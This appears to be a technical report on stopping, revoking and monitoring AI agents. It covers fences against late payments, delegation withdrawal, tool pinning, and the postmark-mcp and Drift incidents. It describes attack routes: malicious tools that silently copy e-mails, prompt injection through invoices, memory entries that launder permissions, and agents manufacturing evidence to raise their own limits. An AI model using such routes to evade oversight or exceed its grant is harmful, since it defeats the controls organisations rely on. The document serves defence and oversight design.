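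The common protocols for agents allow a caller to cancel a long task. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents pass tasks to each other. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancellation is cooperative in both. An MCP cancellation changes the recorded state of the task, but the underlying work may take time to stop. A2A specifies an attempt to cancel and does not guarantee that all the work has stopped. This design is sensible because a task may already be irreversible in another company's system, but it makes a confirmation weak evidence that the work has stopped. An organisation also cannot simply rely on the software that runs the agent, because Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent frameworks and found their stop functions unreliable.

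Whether and how staff can stop a task depends on how far it has progressed. They can often discard a task that the agent has only proposed. A task that another system has accepted may sit in a queue that survives a restart. A running task may have already passed credentials to others, and a nearly finished one may complete before the cancellation arrives.

Zhu and Wang construct a case in which all the usual signs that a suspension has worked are present, but the work still goes ahead. In an invoice version of this case, an agent would ask a payment provider to reserve $2,000 for a supplier. It then leaves a message in a queue for a payment worker, another agent that completes reservations for several departments. Staff notice a problem, cancel the invoice agent's task and receive a confirmation. They also revoke its token and check that its process has ended. But the queue had accepted the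 message before staff cancelled the task, so the worker reads it and completes the payment using its own access to the provider.

The staff's observations were all accurate. The confirmation showed that one system had accepted a request to cancel, and the end of the process showed that one program had stopped. Revoking the token could not have stopped the payment, because the provider did not need to check the token again.

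The stop delay used in the first section's bound on loss had not ended when staff believed they had finished, because the provider accepted a new action afterwards. An organisation that measures the delay only until it revokes the token will underestimate how much it can lose.

### Ending the old authority at every system

Zhu and Wang's remedy gives each grant of authority a version number. Suppose the finance department's current grant to the invoice agent is version 7. The shutdown begins when a central ledger records that version 7 has ended. After that, nobody can use version 7 to issue credentials, delegate tasks or extend permissions. The same ledger entry fixes the list of systems and queues that work under version 7 can reach, and the list of messages already sent between them. The entry does not yet block work the agent has already started.

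The organisation then has to find that work. A coordinating program queries each system on the list for everything that relies on version 7, including running tasks, credentials, queued messages, timers and reservations.

Each receiving system also installs a fence, a rule to refuse any action under version 7. The fence must be installed where the action takes effect, so in the invoice case the payment provider itself would refuse to complete the reservation. Systems will learn of the shutdown at different times, and some requests will arrive in the meantime. Each system uses its own order of events to identify and refuse requests that arrive after its fence, without comparing clocks with other systems. It may let anything it accepted earlier run to completion, but it must issue a signed receipt for it.

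Messages in transit could still be missed. Suppose one system reports that it has no outgoing messages and then sends one, while another reports that it has no incoming messages and then accepts it. Both reports were true, but a job was missed. Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between systems a unique identifier. Each record of a message being sent must have exactly one matching record of its outcome, which may be that a known task accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel each other out.

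Each system then signs a report, and an independent verifier combines the reports into a verdict. "Quiescent" means every system on the list has installed its fence and the evidence accounts for all work under the old authority. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something specific that is still open, such as a live task or an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. If the verifier has found an open job, the verdict is "not quiescent" even when other reports have yet to arrive. A timeout never counts as success.

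After a result of "not quiescent", the people handling an incident have to close a particular job. After "indeterminate", they have to find out what a system has done, or cut that system off if they cannot. "Quiescent" means only that the old authority can cause no new action at the listed systems. Payments accepted before a fence went up still stand, and somebody has to recover any that were wrong.

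### The 17-case test

Zhu and Wang tested an implementation of this protocol in 17 cases. The tests used a separate worker process and replaced real payments with harmless records. The most informative cases compare three ways of stopping the same late action. In each, the worker scheduled the action, received and acknowledged an instruction to cancel it, and then attempted it anyway.

| Steps taken to stop the action | Cases | Result |
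|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The receiving system accepted the late action in both |
| Old authority ended, no fence | 1 | The receiving system accepted the late action |
| Old authority ended, fence installed | 2 | The receiving system refused the late action in both |

The fence also held in one case where the ledger restarted after the shutdown, and in another where a second process started with an out-of-date copy of the ledger. When the researchers withheld a system's evidence or left out a fence, the verdict was correctly "indeterminate". All 17 cases ended as the researchers had specified. A separately written checker gave the same result in every case and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified and given matching checksums.

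The comparison is good evidence that the fence caused the difference, because the worker behaved the same way each time. It doesn't show how often cancelled agents cause late effects in practice, since the researchers programmed the worker to cause them. No live provider took part, and labels such as MCP and A2A described only types of connection. Zhu and Wang analysed token revocation and process termination only on paper, without running them as comparisons. Their proof that the verifier never wrongly declares a shutdown complete covers many systems at once, but it assumes that every system on the list enforces its fence and reports accurately.

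An outside supplier may be unable to list unfinished jobs, install a fence or confirm an outcome, in which case the verdict stays "indeterminate", possibly for good. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, explains that an organisation can act alone only while it governs every agent in the system, and depends on agreed rules once its agents share an environment with other organisations. The customer using the invoice agent therefore needs the payment provider to agree to these functions before the agent makes its first reservation. Without that agreement, the customer can ask the provider to block the payment by hand, but cannot count on the provider acting in time.

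### Agents with a second source of authority

Stopping everything that received work from the invoice agent would close the queue's route to the payment provider. It would also stop the payment worker for all the other departments that use it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more exact rule for withdrawing a single delegation. An agent should lose its authority only if every route from a trusted source to that agent runs through the withdrawn delegation:

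$$T(e) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

*G* is the network of delegations, *e* is the delegation to be withdrawn, and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that a trusted source can reach through valid delegations. *T*(*e*) therefore contains the agents that lose all authority when *e* is withdrawn.

Suppose the finance and purchasing departments have both delegated authority to the payment worker, which has delegated some of it to an e-mail agent. If finance withdraws its delegation, both agents keep the authority that comes from purchasing, so the rule stops neither. Software that stops everything below the withdrawn delegation would wrongly stop both. Software can also stop too few agents when a chain crosses into another company. If it follows the chain only through its own company's records, it may stop the worker but miss a supplier's agent further along that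 has no other source of authority.

If finance and purchasing both withdraw their delegations at the same moment, software that processes each request separately will treat the worker as still authorized by the other department. The worker then continues with no valid authority. To prevent this, the software has to remove both delegations before it determines which workers are affected.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on LangGraph, a framework for building systems of agents, by running 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had more than one source of authority. In 320 instances across the 500 runs, stopping everything below a withdrawn delegation would have stopped a shared agent that still had another source, and the rule kept the agent running every time. The 500 runs repeat only 25 combinations, and the share of workflows with shared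 agents depends on which workflows the researchers chose. But the result follows from the definition, so a larger test would mostly show how often the problem arises.

The rule determines which agents may continue, but it does not deliver the withdrawal to agents or deal with jobs they have already begun. Zhu and Wang add a condition for those jobs. If the worker also has authority from purchasing, it may finish finance's payment only if purchasing has a current grant that covers the payment and the system makes a new decision to allow that exact payment under that grant, with no wider effect than before. If the payment needed approval from both departments, it cannot continue once either approval is lost. Without this condition, work that finance had stopped could continue under purchasing's authority.

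Keeping a shared agent running is reasonable when the problem lies with the agent that delegated to it, but more dangerous when the problem may have spread. If a malicious invoice took over the invoice agent, the message in the queue may contain the same instructions, and the worker may already have read them. Suspending the worker as well is then safer, although this disrupts purchasing. Liu and colleagues consider it appropriate to remove all of an agent's authority when somebody has stolen its key.

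### Restoring and retiring an agent

Restoring an agent can also restart its old work. Suppose the gate checks only whether the agent is active, and a queued payment keeps retrying during a two-day suspension. Staff pay the supplier by hand. When someone restores the agent, the next retry passes the gate and the supplier gets paid twice. Tokens can cause a similar problem. In GDP Labs' system, a token that hasn't expired when the investigation ends still works afterwards, with all its previous permissions.

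Zhu and Wang's version numbers prevent both problems, as long as the gate and the payment service check them. Version 7 never becomes valid again, so the queued payment stays blocked. The restored agent can work only under a new grant, which someone has to authorise separately. Suspension should therefore permanently revoke an agent's old credentials, even if the agent can later be restored.

Zhu and Wang do not discuss when an organisation should restore an agent, but some conditions follow from their protocol. The verdict on the old authority should be "quiescent". If one supplier leaves it at "indeterminate", staff could restore the agent without access to that supplier. They should compare the receipts for payments accepted before the fences with the bank's records, because an agent that resumes from an old list may pay the same invoices again. The agent and its tools may also have changed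 during the suspension, so staff should run both validity checks before the new grant. Lower payment limits would be sensible at first, at least until someone has found the cause of the incident.

Organisations also need to retire agents that nobody uses. Microsoft's *Manage agent lifecycle and access* describes how Agent 365, the company's management product, identifies inactive agents and flags those without an owner. Entra Diff records a trial policy for Entra that notifies the owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. The long gap before deletion preserves agents that run rarely, such as one that prepares an annual tax filing. That agent would still be disabled each year, and someone would have to remember to re-enable it in time.

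Deleting an agent requires more care than disabling it. If an administrator deletes a template, Microsoft automatically removes all the agent identities created from it. Deletion can be reversed for 30 days and is then permanent, according to another Microsoft guide. An organisation that needs the records for longer should store them elsewhere before it deletes the identity. It should also complete the same shutdown as for a suspension, including queues and suppliers. An agent can be inactive for 90 days and still have a payment scheduled for day 100. If that payment goes wrong after the identity has been deleted, staff will find it much harder to work out who authorised it.

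## Checking and withdrawing tools: the Postmark and Drift incidents

An agent that works as its owner intended can still do harm through a tool that has changed since its approval. Suspending the agent is a poor remedy because other agents may use the same tool. The organisation has to notice the change and withdraw the tool from every agent that uses it.

### Well formed, executable and approved

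Most software already makes two checks on a call to another program. Neither tests whether the tool itself is still approved, though they are easily mistaken for such a test. Sigdel and Baral (2026) define both in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. A call has interface validity if it matches what the tool declares it accepts, with every required field present, in the right format and within the permitted range. A well-formed call has execution validity if the system can also carry it out at that moment.

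| Question | A payment call that fails | What the gate compares |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call well formed? | The amount is missing | The call with the tool's schema |
| Can the system execute it now? | The account is closed | The call with the current state of the bank's systems |
| Is the tool still approved? | A new version arrived overnight | The tool with its entry in the register |

A malicious copy of the payment tool would pass the checks on form and execution every time, because it would accept the same fields and make real payments.

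None of these checks catches what Sigdel and Baral call "semantic misuse", a well-formed call that uses the wrong tool or doesn't advance the task. In a pilot, they gave a very small language model the same information about its tools in ordinary prose or as a formal schema. The schemas reduced malformed calls but not semantic misuse, and the model completed none of its tasks in any condition. A larger model would surely do better, so the pilot is mainly useful for distinguishing these kinds of failure.

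### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use Postmark to send e-mails such as receipts and password resets from their software. In 2025 its owner was developing an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and had put the code on GitHub. Somebody else copied the code and uploaded it under the same name, postmark-mcp, to npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. According to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), version 1.0.0 appeared on 15 September 2025 and version 1.0.18 on 17 September. According to The Hacker News (2025), version 1.0.16, the first malicious one, was also released on 17 September. From that version on, the tool blind-copied outgoing messages to an outside address.

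In version 1.0.18, whose code Snyk published in full, the tool has separate functions for ordinary messages and for messages built from a template. Only the function for ordinary messages adds the hidden copy, so Koi, the security company that discovered the change, slightly overstated its reach when it wrote that the tool copied every e-mail. After sending a message, the tool returns a confirmation with the recipient and the subject, so nothing the agent receives would reveal the copy.

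When Koi contacted the developer, he did not reply but deleted the package from npm by 25 September. Installed copies kept working, so users had to find and remove them. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the entry for this package in a public database of software flaws, dates from 26 September, nine days after the malicious release, so a gate that blocked only publicly known malware would have reacted late.

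Estimates of the damage are based on little evidence. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that a fifth were in active use, treated these as 300 organisations and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 e-mails a day. That gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen e-mails a day. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* gave the same range as a total rather than a daily figure, and added that the true scope may have been smaller.

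The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads of postmark-mcp over the package's whole life, but it probably had fewer users than that. npm's *numeric precision matters*, an older explanation of how the registry counts downloads, lists mirrors, build servers and robots among the downloaders. Each new version triggers more automated downloads. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a different attack, in which hundreds of harmless versions helped push a package past 50,000 downloads in three days. If the developer of postmark-mcp skipped no version numbers, he published 19 versions with an average of about 86 downloads each, and automated systems could account for much of that. Neither Koi nor Snyk names an organisation that lost e-mails.

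Koi describes a developer who earned trust over 15 harmless versions and then betrayed it, and warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. According to Snyk's dates, the harmless versions all appeared within about two days, so a long list of versions is weak evidence that a tool is safe. A ban on installing packages less than a month old would have kept this one out entirely, but it would also delay urgent fixes.

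### Which check would have caught it

An approved list would have blocked postmark-mcp from its first version, but only if it recorded the supplier and source as well as the name. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so any package there under its name was fake. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) also concludes that using the genuine server from GitHub would have avoided the attack. But whoever approved the tool would have had to check Postmark's own documentation to find the genuine source. An approved list also doesn't help when the genuine supplier ships a bad update.

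An organisation can control updates by pinning a tool's version, which means recording the exact version it approved and installing nothing newer until someone approves that too. A company that had pinned version 1.0.15 would not have installed the later version that added the hidden copy.

The gate should compare a hash of the installed file rather than rely on the version number alone, because the publisher writes that number. The malicious release was numbered 1.0.18 on npm, 1.0.14 in the package's own description file, and 1.0.0 in the information the server sent to agents. npm no longer lets publishers overwrite an existing version, so the same number there should always lead to the same file, but other sources may have no such rule.

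The hash also has to cover the other packages a tool needs. The description file in postmark-mcp lists five, and for each it accepts a range of newer versions. A company could keep postmark-mcp at one version and still receive new code through any of the five.

Pinning preserves whatever the organisation approved, including its faults. A company that first installed the package on 18 September would have pinned a malicious version, and the hash would have matched at every call. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves them, so a company that pins its tools needs people to review updates promptly.

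A digital signature lets anyone with the publisher's public key confirm that the holder of the matching private key signed a file and that nobody has altered it since. This catches a file that somebody swapped on a mirror or during download. It would not have caught a malicious version of postmark-mcp that the developer had signed himself, unless the register required Postmark's own key. A signature also gives no protection if an intruder gets the supplier's private key.

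The gate can also store a hash of each tool's name, description and schema and compare it with a fresh hash whenever the agent connects. This catches a new function, or new wording in a description that might carry a prompt injection. It would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, because the address for the hidden copy was written into the code and the tool's declared fields stayed the same.

For a remote tool, which runs on the supplier's computers, the description may be the only part the customer can check for changes. The supplier can change how the tool works without changing its description. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, warns against treating remote MCP servers as no riskier than local tools. A customer can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, but neither a dishonest supplier nor an intruder in the supplier's systems will give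 that notice.

The remaining option is to check what the tool does. Users could find the blind copies in Postmark's delivery logs, and Snyk told them to look. A filter between the tool and Postmark that refused unapproved recipients would have blocked the first copied message, whichever version of the tool the customer had installed. The check has to come after the tool because the agent's request was harmless when it passed the gate. Knight Capital's checks failed for the same reason, since they examined orders before the router corrupted them.

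After any change to its file, description, supplier or permissions, a tool should be treated as unapproved until somebody has reviewed the change. A reviewer comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous version would have seen almost no changes except the line with the outside address. Reviewing every update is hardly practical for a tool with 19 versions in three days, but an organisation can review only the versions it wants to install.

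### The Drift tokens

Drift, owned by Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It held access tokens for those companies' accounts with other services, most importantly Salesforce, which stores their customer records. In August 2025 an attacker used stolen copies of those tokens to export the records.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of the theft. Salesloft's *Trust Center* contains its customer notices and a summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) is a log of the interruption that followed.

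| Date in 2025 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | The intrusion begins | Salesloft |
| March to June | The attacker downloads code from Salesloft's GitHub account and explores its systems | Salesloft |
| 8 August | First known misuse of Drift's tokens at Salesforce | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | The attacker reads e-mail in a few Google accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 18 August | Last misuse at Salesforce that Google dates | Larsen and colleagues |
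| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Larsen and colleagues |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of e-mail tokens and revokes them; Salesforce cuts off all Salesloft products | Larsen and colleagues; Salesloft |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Salesloft |
| 7 September | Salesforce reconnects Salesloft, without Drift | Salesloft |
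| 16 September | Drift comes back online | Salesloft |

The mass revocation came 12 days after the first known misuse and at least two days after the last misuse that Google dates, so the attacker may already have finished with Salesforce. For e-mail, the gap between the first known misuse and revocation was 19 days. Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, and nobody revoked the e-mail tokens until Google found that the attacker had used them too.

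Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News (2025) also reported that, by early September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them. Many of the others may have lost data without announcing it, or had tokens at risk that the attacker never used.

None of the checks in the previous part would have stopped the theft. Drift was an approved tool from a genuine supplier, the attacker did not need to alter it, and the tokens were real. The clearest sign of trouble was that the requests came from rented servers and from Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Salesloft had a list of the network addresses that Drift used, and after the theft it told other companies to suspect any use of a Drift token from another address. If the receiving services had enforced this list beforehand, they would have refused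 the attacker's requests. But the attacker had also been inside Drift's own cloud systems and might have found a way to send requests from there.

A limit on how much one request can return would have helped too. In one query, the attacker requested up to 10,000 customer support cases. The attacker then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to other services. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable those credentials, so each affected company had to search its own records for secrets and replace any it found.

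Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which are fixed passwords for programs, had to revoke those keys themselves in each service. To withdraw a tool quickly, an organisation needs a list of every credential the tool holds and who can cancel each one.

### What customers lost when Salesforce cut the connection

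Martin reported in *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations (Except Drift) Following Hacks* that Salesforce disabled the connection to Drift on 28 August and every Salesloft product later the same day. A Salesforce spokesman told IT Brew (2025) that the block would last "until further notice", and it lasted ten days.

During that time, customers could still phone and e-mail prospects through Salesloft and load contacts from a file. But Salesloft no longer recorded those activities in Salesforce or received changes made there. Automatic rules that depended on Salesforce data did not run, and the screens for deals and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. When Salesforce restored the connection, the two systems had not exchanged data for ten days, so Salesloft's staff had to reconcile the records with each customer before switching the exchange back on. Salesloft did not close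 the incident in its log until 29 October.

Drift's own customers lost more, because the chat agent disappeared from their websites for 11 days and its connections to other services came back gradually. Salesforce kept Drift disabled even after readmitting the rest of Salesloft, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In March 2026 Salesloft's parent company announced that it would gradually retire Drift, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026). The company presented the retirement as part of a new partnership, so it is not clear whether the theft contributed.

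Mandiant later found that the attacker had explored the main Salesloft product only to a limited extent, and confirmed that the product's systems were separate from Drift's. In hindsight, Salesforce could have left the main product connected, but it could not have known that on 28 August, when the extent of the intrusion was still unclear. The wider block mostly inconvenienced sales teams. If a supplier can prove in advance that its products are separate, its customers are more likely to lose only the compromised one.

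Salesloft's other AI agents, which research customers and write e-mails, kept running on the last data they had received from Salesforce. Salesloft presented this as good news, and it probably was for sales e-mails, but it would be dangerous for the invoice agent. If an organisation withdraws the tool that looks up suppliers' bank details but leaves the payment tool available, the agent may use an old copy of those details, perhaps paying an account that the supplier has since reported as compromised. Before withdrawing a tool, staff should know which actions depend on fresh information from it, and the gate should refuse those actions as well.

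### When a tool disappears during a call

Suppose the gate has just released a $2,000 payment to a provider when a security officer withdraws that provider and cuts the connection. No reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the provider did nothing or made the payment and the confirmation got lost. If the agent now sends the payment through another provider, the supplier may receive $4,000.

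Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested ways of handling this problem. They built a control program that stands between an agent and its suppliers, the services that carry out its calls. Before each call, the program applies a rule like the gate's in the first section. The rule has seven conditions, which concern the supplier's approval, contract and version, the sensitivity of the data, where the data may be held, the type of action, and whether the supplier is working properly.

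If a supplier confirms that it did nothing, the program tries the next one. If the program can't tell whether the supplier acted, it stops, records which supplier it was, and sends any retry only to that supplier. Each action carries an identifying key, so a supplier that stores past keys can recognise a retry and avoid acting twice.

The experiment used scripted requests and simulated suppliers on a single computer, with no language model. It tested four ways of responding to 12 kinds of fault, each with 50 variations of the request, for a total of 2,400 episodes. The four were the control program, a separately written program with the same cautious rules, a program that tried another supplier after every error, and a program that gave up after every error.

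When a supplier definitely refused, the control program completed all 50 requests through another supplier, once each, while a policy of giving up after the refusal completed none. When a supplier had acted but its reply was lost, malformed or lacked proof, trying another supplier repeated the action in all 50 cases of each kind. The control program stopped in all of these cases and never duplicated an action at a second supplier.

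The control program's caution caused delays in 50 episodes where the supplier timed out before doing anything. Trying another supplier completed every request safely in these episodes, while the control program completed none straight away. An agent can't tell from a timeout whether the supplier has already acted, so the right response depends on the action. A second copy of a payment reminder does little harm, so an agent could reasonably send it again. A payment should wait until somebody has asked the provider or checked the bank statement.

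Retrying with the same supplier is safe only if that supplier recognises the key. When the simulated supplier did not, the retry repeated the action in all 50 cases.

Waghmare and Sufi also ended the process by force at different moments, restarted it and reversed the order of preferred suppliers. All 60 of these episodes eventually reported success, yet 25 contained a duplicate action. The duplicates had two causes:

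| When the process ended | Record kept in memory only | Record kept on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the supplier acted | No duplicates | No duplicates |
| After the supplier acted, before its reply | 10 of 10, at a second supplier | 5 of 10, all where the supplier did not recognise keys |
| After the reply, before the agent received it | 10 of 10 | No duplicates |

An organisation therefore needs both a record that survives a restart and suppliers that recognise repeated keys. Keeping the record on disk raised the median time per call in this test from 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds, which is negligible for the invoice agent.

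These counts do not measure how often duplicates occur in practice, because the researchers chose the faults and the simulated suppliers behaved the same way every time. The separately written program produced the same outcome as the control program for every fault. Waghmare and Sufi see this as limiting what they can claim for their product, and it means an organisation can build the same protection from standard parts.

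Unlike the scripts, a real agent may forget an earlier attempt or plan the task afresh, and then request the same payment under a new key. The control program would treat that request as a new action. The software around the agent should therefore set the key, not the agent. For invoices, it could derive the key from the supplier and the invoice number, so that every request for the same invoice carries the same key.

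Withdrawing a tool can also make it harder to find out what it did. After a lost reply, the safe course is to go back to the same provider, but a provider that is no longer approved fails the gate's check. The organisation should keep a way to look up past payments without being able to start new ones, such as a read-only login for staff. If the provider may be compromised, its answer is weak evidence and the bank's records are better.

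There is often no second supplier. Waghmare and Sufi cite the European Central Bank's finding that banks considered 82% of their externally outsourced critical functions difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Where a replacement does exist, it needs its own approval, which can be given without any testing. Their program accepts a record of a supplier change if the process, the data contract and the authority rules are unchanged, the new supplier meets the contract, and it gives the expected result in every test case. When they tried all 160 combinations in a small set of such records, the program accepted four, one of which contained no test cases. A record with no test cases automatically meets the condition that every test passes, so a reviewer should check how many tests there were.

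### Guidance and the state of tool registries

AWS's guide covers much of the approval process. It requires that agents use a tool only after a documented security review and after the organisation has registered the tool with a fixed version, a classification of the data it handles and an expiry date for the review. The guide ranks organisations on five levels. Organisations at the first level have no register, those at the second have a shared list that works only if reviewers are disciplined, and those at the third have a register under version control. At the fourth level, a gateway checks every call against deny-by-default rules, and at the fifth, the system removes expired tools automatically.

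The order is mostly sensible, but removal of expired tools comes too late. Once a gateway checks every call, it can easily compare today's date with the tool's expiry date, so there is little reason to leave an expired tool in use until everything else is in place. The upper levels also name Amazon products, so a company that uses other systems will have to find equivalents.

AWS warns against relying on a register that is only a document. Agents can discover tools by asking the servers they connect to, so a list that no gateway enforces will not stop them from using an unreviewed tool. An organisation also cannot substitute a public registry for its own register of approved tools, because a public listing shows only that a tool is available. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 public agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, and surveys that found tool-discovery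 protocols still immature in security and identity. Semgrep noted in October 2025 that MCP itself offered no security controls beyond the user's decision to run a server and perhaps a key for the service behind it.

*Tool Chain Validation and Sanitization*, from FINOS, a foundation through which financial firms develop open-source software, deals with the stage after AWS's approval process, when an agent uses the tools. It does not cover their versions, signatures or withdrawal. FINOS wants firms to check at each call that the tool suits the task, so that an agent answering an account inquiry can only read customer data. It also wants them to check the values in the call, such as account numbers and amounts, and the order in which the agent uses its tools, and to log the agent's reasons for choosing a tool. In the Postmark case those reasons would have looked sound, because the agent had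 an e-mail to send and chose the tool for sending it.

The FINOS rules on sequences matter most when an agent's set of tools grows. A tool that reads supplier records and a tool that sends e-mail may each be safe alone, but an agent with both can send the records to an outsider. Adding a seventh tool to an agent that has six creates six new pairs, and reviewing the new tool by itself would miss all of them. FINOS recommends listing tools that an agent may not combine, and setting points in a sequence where a person must approve the next step. In this example, a person would have to approve any e-mail to an outside address after the agent has opened the supplier records.

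## Checking that an agent is still the one that was approved

An agent can change as much as its tools can, and its credential will still work. Suppose a finance department approves the invoice agent in January. By June, the supplier of its language model has moved to a newer version, a colleague has added three lines to its instructions, and its memory holds notes on 2,000 invoices. The manager who approved it has left the company. The department has started using it for staff expense claims, and every service it calls still accepts the January credential.

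Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may take that action for that person or task. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which concerns robots and other embodied agents that keep learning, attributes the problem to delegated credentials, because their scope is fixed when someone grants them and nothing the agent learns later triggers a new authorisation. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes the result as a system that keeps running with no visible fault after the reason for authorising it has gone.

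Memory is probably the hardest part of an agent to monitor, because the agent changes it during ordinary work. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers wrote an agent's own log lines back into its history for three rounds and gave a control group neutral text instead. The software that maintained the memory then created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own lines, compared with 4 in the control group. In nearly all the failures that arose from these lines, the software had treated an order, an escalation or even a refusal as permission.

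The damage was mostly to legitimate work. The rate of legitimate actions ended 14.3 percentage points below the control, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points. Finance tasks showed no effect, which is mildly reassuring for an invoice agent. But writing the lines back once also had no effect, and the loss built up over the rounds, so a test on the day of approval would have missed it.

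### What the register has to record

The gate can detect a change only in something the register describes. The entry outlined in the first section would reveal the new model and the three extra lines, but its owner's name would be out of date, and nothing in it would rule out the expense claims. The register should therefore also include a deputy owner and a purpose specific enough to exclude such claims. It should list the agent's limits, the date and results of its last tests, and the changes allowed without a new approval.

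Public registries would hold much less. A draft format hosted by the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, lists an agent's identifier and version, its publisher, a security contact and the date of the last update. Another draft hosted by the IETF (2026) gives each agent a signed founding document and derives the agent's identifier from a hash of it. The document is never reissued, so the identifier stays the same for the agent's whole life. This helps an auditor trace old payments, but the identifier would not show whether the agent had changed since it was created. Both drafts are proposals, not standards.

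A hash of everything would catch every change but make the agent unusable, because if the invoice agent adds a note to its memory after each payment, it would fail the check before the next one. Hashes suit the instructions and the list of tools, which should change only when somebody decides to change them. For a model that runs on the supplier's computers, the customer usually has to rely on the version name that the supplier reports. Memory needs a rule about its contents and a record of where each entry came from. A rule that every permission must cite a decision by a named person would have excluded all 171 records in the experiment.

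### Agents without an owner

An agent without an owner may work well, but nobody will receive its alerts. If the invoice agent goes wrong at six on a Friday evening and the alert goes to a former employee's mailbox, nobody may read it until nine on Monday. At up to $100,000 an hour, the agent could pay out $6.3 million in those 63 hours.

Microsoft's Agent 365 flags agents whose owner has left, but the flag does not by itself stop them, so an organisation has to decide what to do about them. It is better to pass the agent to the deputy on the owner's last day, with lower limits, and suspend it if the deputy has not accepted it within a few days. Suspending every agent on the day its owner resigns would be safe but would delay payments to suppliers. The deputy should also confirm the agent's purpose and current settings, because a name in the register does not show that the person knows what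 the agent does.

### Authority beneath a fixed ceiling

Some of the changes since January might justify giving the agent more authority. For example, a newer model may read invoices more accurately. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) model how an agent's authority could grow and shrink without exceeding a limit the user has set.

When the user authorises an agent, the grant fixes a ceiling, a smaller amount of authority that is active at the start, and a "transition envelope", which is a list of the kinds of change that the grant survives. A monitor outside the agent, which does the work of the gate, applies this rule at every step:

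$$P_t = P_t^{\text{prop}} \cap B$$

*B*, the ceiling, is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under this grant. $P_t^{\text{prop}}$ is the authority proposed for time *t*, and the agent gets $P_t$, the part of that proposal that lies within *B*.

Suppose the user's grant sets a ceiling of $2,500 on payments to approved suppliers, and the agent starts with a limit of $500. Under the grant, the limit can rise to $2,500 after a clerk has checked 200 of the agent's payments and found no errors. If someone then proposes $10,000 based on the agent's record, the limit stays at $2,500, because only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. Lowering the limit requires no evidence. Swapping one permission for another counts as an increase, so an agent would have to meet the evidence condition before it could give up e-mailing suppliers in return for editing their records.

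The envelope applies regardless of these amounts. If the model supplier changes and the grant does not list that change, the monitor suspends the grant before the next action, even if that action is a $5 payment.

Zhang and Zhang sort the relevant changes into six overlapping classes. The table gives their usual response to each, with examples from the invoice agent.

| What changes | Invoice example | Response |
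|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The supplier replaces the model | Measure the agent again; continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools and access | The agent receives a new credential | Work out its authority again; narrow it or request a specific new grant |
| Delegation | The agent passes foreign invoices to a second agent | Give the second agent less authority, tied to that task |
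| Phase of the task | The agent moves from drafting payments to issuing them | Give each phase its own permission |
| Sources the agent trusts | A supplier's e-mail becomes a standing note in memory | Track where the note came from; review it before any high-impact action |
| Safeguards | Someone switches off the payment log | Refuse actions until someone outside the agent's authority deals with the change |

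Any check on the agent's configuration would miss the change in the fourth row, since the model, instructions and tools are the same before and after. The gate therefore has to track which phase the task has reached. Of the six changes, only a weakened safeguard seems to call for immediate suspension in every case, because the other responses depend on the safeguards working. A new model or new instructions call for a new test, and a new helper agent or an untrusted note calls for a temporarily narrower permission.

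### What good behaviour can prove

A record of 200 correct payments is evidence that the agent handles ordinary invoices well, but only weak evidence of how it will respond to an invoice that contains a prompt injection. An agent may also be able to produce this evidence itself, for example by marking its own payments as reconciled. A hijacked agent could then raise its limit to the $2,500 ceiling, so the user would have to treat $2,500 as the exposure from the first day, even if the active limit was lower.

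A limit below the ceiling therefore counts as a security measure only if the agent can't supply everything needed to pass it. The clerk's check meets this condition if the agent can't forge it. Zhang and Zhang apply the same reasoning to "earned autonomy" schemes, in which an agent with a good record moves up through stages until it works unsupervised. If the agent can reach the last stage through its own conduct alone, the real limit on harm is what it can do at that stage.

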